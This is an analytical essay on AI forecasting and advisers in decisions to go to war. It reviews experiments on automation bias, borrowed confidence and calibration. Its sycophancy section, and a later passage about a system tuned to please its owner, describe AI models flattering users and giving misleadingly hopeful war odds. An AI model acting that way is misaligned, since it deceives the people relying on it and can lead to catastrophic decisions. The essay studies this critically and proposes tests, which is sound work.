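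The contrast with Payne's games may come partly from what people asked the models to do. A forecasting program only has to be accurate, whereas Payne's models had to forecast while playing a leader with a personality, a reputation and a strong reason to win. Researchers could test this by asking a model that took no part in the games to predict each move from the records. If it made fewer serious errors than the players, a government would have good reason to separate the system that estimates the odds from any system that proposes a strategy.

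Some professional forecasters doubt that AI has caught up with them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* says that the firm has not found language models equal to its superforecasters in its client work, though it admits the sample is small. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the question. The paper also cites the professionals' large lead on Metaculus, but that lead had almost disappeared by spring 2026. Its stronger objections are that Metaculus's questions are short-term and that an AI system that relies on market prices will move with the market even when the market overreacts.

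### Why war is harder to forecast

A president considering a secret attack has no market price to consult. He needs to know what will happen if he attacks and what will happen if he does not, and most questions in the contests do not take this form. Alexander calls such questions conditional forecasts and says we don't yet know how well AI forecasters handle them. They are difficult to score because only one of the two forecasts can be checked. If the president does not attack, nobody will find out whether the forecast of victory was right.

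Major wars also give forecasting systems little practice, because they are rare and each differs from the last in its weapons, leaders and allies. For more common events, developers can check a system against hundreds of results a year and correct its faults. A system that has learned suitable caution from many elections and economic reports may still be too confident or too cautious about a landing in Cuba or the closure of a strait.

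In war, the enemy also tries to mislead the forecaster, which rarely happens in forecasts of inflation. The forecaster's own side may mislead it too. If Putin had asked an AI system about Ukraine in early 2022 and given it his officials' reports on the Russian army, it might have repeated their mistakes. It could still have noticed that the plan had no alternative if the advance failed, since that weakness was visible in the plan itself. But language models sometimes make things up, and League and Dawson warn that the models routinely present their answers with high confidence.

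A forecaster can also have a good record and still be badly wrong about rare disasters. If 3% of attacks of a certain kind lead to catastrophe, a forecaster who always puts the risk at 1% understates it by a factor of three, but this error worsens their average Brier score by only 0.0004 (0.02 squared). Saying 50% about events that happen 60% of the time would worsen it 25 times as much.

Simulations might help with events too rare to learn from directly. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* argues that strategic catastrophes come less from irrationality than from "overconfidence in simple models of how wars will unfold". It suggests that leaders could use AI to explore many possible courses of a crisis and see where escalation tends to get out of control. Payne points out that models can play thousands of games, which would be far too expensive with people.

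Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that war games that rely on language models should not inform military planning without a safety case that others can audit. One reason is that a model may decide both what a player attempts and what happens as a result. If the model wrongly assumes that an enemy army will collapse once its leaders are dead, the army will collapse in game after game, and victory in 900 of 1,000 games would not mean that the real chance of victory was 90%. Running more games would only make the mistaken estimate look more precise. The 100 defeats could still be useful, because a leader could ask his staff how each one happened and whether their plan addresses it.

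## People deciding with an AI adviser

A good forecast helps only if the person who receives it uses it well. A leader may accept an AI system's advice when it is wrong, ignore it when it is right, or become more confident than the advice justifies. Researchers have tested all three possibilities, but on volunteers making much smaller decisions.

### Identifying aircraft at West Point

Automation bias means accepting a machine's output when other evidence should have prompted doubt. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested for it in May 2025 among 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 young people from nine countries, all of whom had attended university and had done the same task in 2022.

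Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy by comparing its wings and tail with a guide. After five practice rounds, they judged ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right. They told participants either that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or that its testing and training were still under way.

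The main results come from the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice for themselves.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | General public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rounds | 1,592 | 516 |
| Participant switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| AI was right, but participant did not switch | 45.1% | 44.4% |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

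The percentages in the second and third rows are shares of all rounds, including the half or so in which the AI was right. The last row covers only the rounds in which it was wrong, and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. On either measure, the cadets were less than half as likely as the public to make a mistake by following the AI.

Kahn and colleagues call the failure to switch after correct advice "algorithm aversion", and conclude that the cadets were just as prone to it as the public. By their account, the crew of the USS Vincennes showed the same distrust in 1988, when they rejected their combat system's correct identification of an Iranian airliner and shot it down. But the figure of about 45% probably exaggerates the cadets' distrust. The 516 rounds are close to the total number of easier rounds in which cadets received any AI advice, so they seem to include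 rounds in which the AI agreed with a correct first answer. A cadet who sensibly kept that answer would then count as having rejected the advice.

The researchers conclude that the cadets trusted the system more appropriately than the public did. Cadets switched in 8.5% of rounds when they had read that the adviser was well tested and in 4.6% when they had read that it was not, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. The cadets' response was reasonable, but the advisers described as well tested were wrong just as often as the others. Officers who rely on such assurances depend on someone else having done the right tests.

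West Point's teaching about AI may explain the cadets' better judgment, though Kahn and colleagues accept that they can't prove this. The cadets were also better at the task, scoring 77% in practice while the public scored 52%, barely better than guessing. Many cadets may therefore have resisted wrong advice because they could see that it was wrong. The difference in judgment remained after the researchers controlled for practice scores, but five rounds measure skill only roughly. The cadets also took the test three years after the public, when people had more experience of AI and its mistakes. Identifying an aircraft in seven seconds is also very different from deciding on a war in two weeks, as a president might.

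### Borrowed confidence

Advice can change people's self-confidence as well as their decisions. In *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), Li, Yang and colleagues asked 270 Americans to judge whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, based on facts such as age, education and occupation, and to say how confident they were. Participants judged 40 people without help, then 40 while seeing an AI's predictions and stated confidence, then another 40 without help. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its stated confidence averaged 80%.

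Participants' confidence in their own judgments moved towards the AI's and stayed somewhat closer to it after they stopped receiving its advice. Some who had been more confident than the AI became less so. But participants were right only 64% of the time, and three-quarters of them were overconfident yet less confident than the AI, so moving towards its confidence made these people more overconfident. A well-calibrated AI can therefore make its users overconfident if they adopt its confidence but lack its knowledge. A leader with an excellent forecasting system could make this mistake whenever he judged something without consulting it.

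Half the participants learned after each answer whether they had been right. Their confidence was not significantly closer to the AI's at the end than at the beginning. Leaders rarely get such quick feedback on their judgments about war.

Koch's review *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (March 2026) describes this experiment as showing that people who had worked with a highly confident AI kept their raised confidence, and that feedback did not eliminate the effect. That claim goes further than the original evidence. Li and colleagues tested only one level of AI confidence, so they could not compare a confident AI with a doubtful one. They also had no group that worked without AI throughout, so part of the change may be explained by practice, or by the tendency of people with unusually high or low ratings to give more ordinary ones later.

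Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, included a comparison group that got no AI advice. They asked 300 people to plan four events, such as a camping trip and a dinner party, and gave a random half of them AI advice on the second and third. They report that the advice made people more confident in their own planning of those two events. The evidence is thin, because the two groups' average confidence did not differ and the effect depended on how confident people had been at the start. The earlier advice made no difference to confidence by the fourth event, which everyone planned alone. These results may differ from Li and colleagues' because the AI in that experiment gave a confidence figure that people could copy, while the planning advice was a list of steps.

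People may also overrate work they did with an AI's help. Koch reports an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues in which 246 people solved logic problems like those on American law school admission tests. Those with AI help scored about 3 points above a baseline, but participants overestimated their own scores by about 4 points. People often overrate themselves without AI, so this does not show that the AI caused the error. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment with 704 people, AI help made no significant difference to how well people predicted their scores on a later test, and every group slightly underestimated itself.

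Leaders who overrate themselves may be the least willing to accept correction from an AI, even though they need it most. In *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023), 249 people answered logic questions with AI advice, and those who overestimated their own performance relied on the AI too little. A tutorial made participants' views of their own ability more accurate, but few people are in a position to give a president that kind of training.

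### Missing steps

The West Point experiment tested whether people accept bad advice, but not whether they notice what good advice leaves out. Colombatto and colleagues tested this by deleting three important steps from the AI's plan for each event. People who received the advice included 55.5% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 43.5% for those who worked alone. But people with the advice included only 18% of the deleted steps, compared with 25% for those who worked alone.

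A war plan could fail in the same way. If an AI system had written a detailed plan for capturing Baghdad in 2003 that left out who would police the city afterwards, the detail might have made the omission harder to notice. Koch describes an experiment with 301 people in which longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling which answers were right.

### An AI that is unsure at the right times

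An AI adviser can reduce these errors if people can tell from its confidence which answers to trust. Calibration alone does not ensure this, because a perfectly calibrated system could give every answer the same confidence.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) tested how much this matters. The study showed 110 people a three-second animation of coloured dots and asked which colour was most common. Participants answered, saw an AI's answer and confidence, and could then change their minds. Each participant got one of five AI assistants at random. The assistants differed in accuracy and in how reliably they were more confident when right than when wrong (the middle column).

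| AI's accuracy | Chance that the AI was more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one | Participants' accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|
| 66% | 50% | 67% |
| 66% | 76% | 69% |
| 66% | 89% | 73% |
| 66% | 99% | 78% |
| 55% | 99% | 78% |

Participants were right about 55% of the time before seeing any advice. The assistant in the last row of the table was no more accurate than they were, but it helped them more than any of the three more accurate assistants at the top did.

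This is because people and AI make different mistakes. Suppose an AI is right with probability *a* and its confidence shows exactly when it is right. A person who is right with probability *h* can follow the AI in those cases and use their own judgment in the rest, for an overall accuracy of *a* + (1 − *a*) × *h*. For the assistant in the last row, *a* was 0.55 and its users' *h* was 0.57, so the best possible result was about 81%, and they reached 78%.

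These participants saw the right answer after each of 100 trials, so they had many chances to learn how to interpret the AI's confidence. A president will face too few wars to learn this way, and the system's record on other questions may be a poor guide to what its confidence means in a decision about war.

### AI sycophancy

An AI system may also agree with its user too readily. Human advisers may flatter a leader to protect their own careers, but a language model can learn to flatter in training. Models learn from human writing, which tends to be affirming, and developers then adjust the models using people's ratings of their answers. People give higher ratings to answers that match their beliefs, as the Asser Institute (2025) explains in *"Digital yes-men"*.

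Suppose the people rating a model's answers can't check a claim, and give 8 out of 10 to an answer that agrees with them and 5 to one that doesn't. Training that raises the average rating will make the model agree with people more often, even if the raters are wrong half the time and nobody wants a model that flatters them.

Jonathan Kwik, a researcher in international law, argues in *Digital Yes-Men* (2025) that sycophantic AI would worsen military officers' existing biases in the short term and lead whole organisations to trust AI too much in the long term. In his example, an AI system tells an officer that a target is clear of civilians when a family has just taken shelter there. His argument is theoretical, and he does not measure how often military systems flatter their users.

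Kwik proposes technical remedies for sycophancy and training for users. Developers can train models on conversations in which someone challenges a false assumption, and penalise the models for agreeing with a user who is wrong. Officers can learn to avoid wording that invites agreement. Asking "Who is in the building?" is safer than asking a system to confirm that the building is empty. Kwik considers training officers essential because he doubts that developers can ever remove sycophancy completely.

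The technical remedies would be hard to apply to a decision for war. Developers can penalise a model for agreeing with a false historical claim because they know the claim is false. They don't know whether next year's invasion would succeed, so they can't tell whether a hopeful forecast is flattery or good judgment. But a government could test for flattery without knowing the outcome, by asking for the odds of success in two messages that are identical except that one comes from an official who favours the war and the other from an official who opposes it. If the odds differ, the system is responding to who is asking.

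### AI in the war room

Toni Erskine, a professor of international politics at the Australian National University, leads a research project on how AI might affect decisions to go to war. *Computer says, “war”?* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) introduces thirteen articles from the project. Erskine and Miller think governments will inevitably use AI more directly in such decisions, though they acknowledge that this is still speculation.

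One contributor, Vold, is fairly optimistic and argues that AI could narrow and rank a commander's options, help him picture how events might unfold, and reduce the effects of tiredness and emotion. Narrowing helps a commander who has too many options, but it would be harmful if it removed the best one. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Kennedy benefited from having a blockade to consider as well as an air strike. A leader could therefore ask an AI system to add options before it ranks them.

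A leader could also ask an AI adviser to argue the enemy's case. In February 2026, for example, Trump's staff could have asked a system how Iran's government might use the Strait of Hormuz if it was fighting for survival. General Caine raised this danger without being prompted by an AI, but an official may keep quiet out of fear for his career, which an AI system doesn't have. The system could also give a probability instead of a phrase like "a fair chance", which Kennedy misunderstood.

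That probability could itself mislead. A figure of 73% looks like a measurement, but if nobody has checked the system's forecasts of wars, nobody knows whether it should be 60%. Erskine and Miller worry that people will mistake a model's output for reasoned judgment and defer to it. They say that language models cannot seek the truth and only predict which symbol comes next. Even if that is right, the forecasts could still be useful. A weather model does not seek the truth either, but its forecasts are useful, and AI programs have matched professional forecasters on other questions.

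Other contributors think AI could weaken the people and institutions around a leader. Renic argues that leaders who rely on AI will not develop the moral and political wisdom to ask the right questions. Erskine and Davis argue that AI could make a government worse at learning and less responsive to foreign criticism. Heng recommends training officials and reorganising institutions to guard against groupthink and automation bias.

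An AI adviser could make dissent harder or easier. A minister who doubted a war plan would have to argue against a system that might have a better forecasting record than hers. But if she could question the same system, she might find a weakness that her colleagues had missed. AI could also let a leader plan a war with very few people. Putin did not tell his specialists that he planned to invade Ukraine, so he did not hear their objections. A leader who could get technical answers from a machine would have even less reason to tell his specialists about such a plan.

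Erskine and Miller point out that the 18 organisations in the American intelligence community may each use different AI systems, which could give a president conflicting recommendations in a crisis. They see this as a danger, but it might be better than all 18 using the same model. Their agreement would then be only weak evidence that they were right, because they could all be making the same mistake.

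AI could also affect leaders' confidence by changing the military balance. Better surveillance and sensors could help a state find its enemy's mobile missiles and track its submarines. Erskine and Miller warn that a leader might then feel confident enough to exploit his nuclear advantage, while a rival who feared losing his weapons might use them first. They do not expect AI to make nuclear forces vulnerable to a disarming strike in the foreseeable future, but think uncertainty about this could itself be dangerous.

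Most of these claims rest on reasoning. One contributor, Lushenko, ran an experiment on what makes American officers trust AI in strategic decisions, but it did not test whether their decisions improve. For several other claims, the closest experimental evidence comes from much simpler tasks.

| Possible effect of AI advice | Basis |
|---|---|
| A leader decides better because the AI is unsure at the right times | Experiment on coloured dots (Li and Steyvers) |
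| Officers accept wrong advice | Experiment on identifying aircraft (Kahn and colleagues) |
| A leader adopts the AI's confidence | Conflicting experiments on guessing incomes (Li and colleagues) and planning events (Colombatto and colleagues) |
| Planners miss what the AI leaves out | Experiment on planning events (Colombatto and colleagues) |
| AI widens the options or argues the enemy's case well | Reasoning |
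| AI weakens dissent or a government's ability to learn | Reasoning |
| Military AI flatters commanders | Reasoning from how developers train language models |

### A superior AI that has never been to war

Suppose a leader has an AI system far stronger than any rival's, and nobody has ever used it in a war. Some extra confidence would be justified, since the system might improve his forecasts and his armed forces, but it would be hard to know how much.

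A leader deciding whether to fight should consider how far he trusts an AI's forecast as well as the forecast itself. Suppose a rival offers him a settlement worth 70 in a dispute over something worth 100, and war would bring him losses worth 10. If the AI puts his chance of victory at 90%, war is worth 80 and he should fight. But if he thinks there is an even chance that the AI is wrong about war and that his real chance is 60%, his overall estimate falls to 75%. War is then worth only 65, and he should accept the settlement.

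Leaders could find it hard to keep those doubts about a system with an impressive record elsewhere. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors with a system that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. The cadets also relied more on an adviser when they read that it was well tested. A leader might hear that his system had passed thousands of tests and not ask whether any resembled a war against an enemy trying to defeat the system.

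The system would also have to estimate how much its own abilities would help in battle. It could not base this estimate on history, because no country has fought with such an advantage. Hawkins had a similar problem in 1961, when he assessed an exile force he had helped to prepare. An honest system might give a wide range of odds, but one that its developers had tuned to please might give the single high figure its owner wanted.

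Without an equally strong system for comparison, the leader's ministers would find it hard to tell which kind they had. The government could also quietly retrain a model whose forecasts the leader disliked. It would be harder to silence a general, who can resign and explain why in public. Ministers would have some protection if an independent body kept a copy of the original model and a record of every question officials asked it. That record would also help later investigators. Logan, another of the project's contributors, worries that AI will make it harder to hold leaders to account for unjust wars, because inquiries rely on the documents that officials produce while deciding.

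A leader who went to war anyway could at least test the system first by asking it to forecast things he could check within days of the first strike, such as how many enemy units would surrender or how many tankers would still pass through a strait. If those forecasts turned out wrong, he would have reason to distrust its forecast of victory while he could still limit the war. Russia's 2022 plan for invading Ukraine included no such checks.
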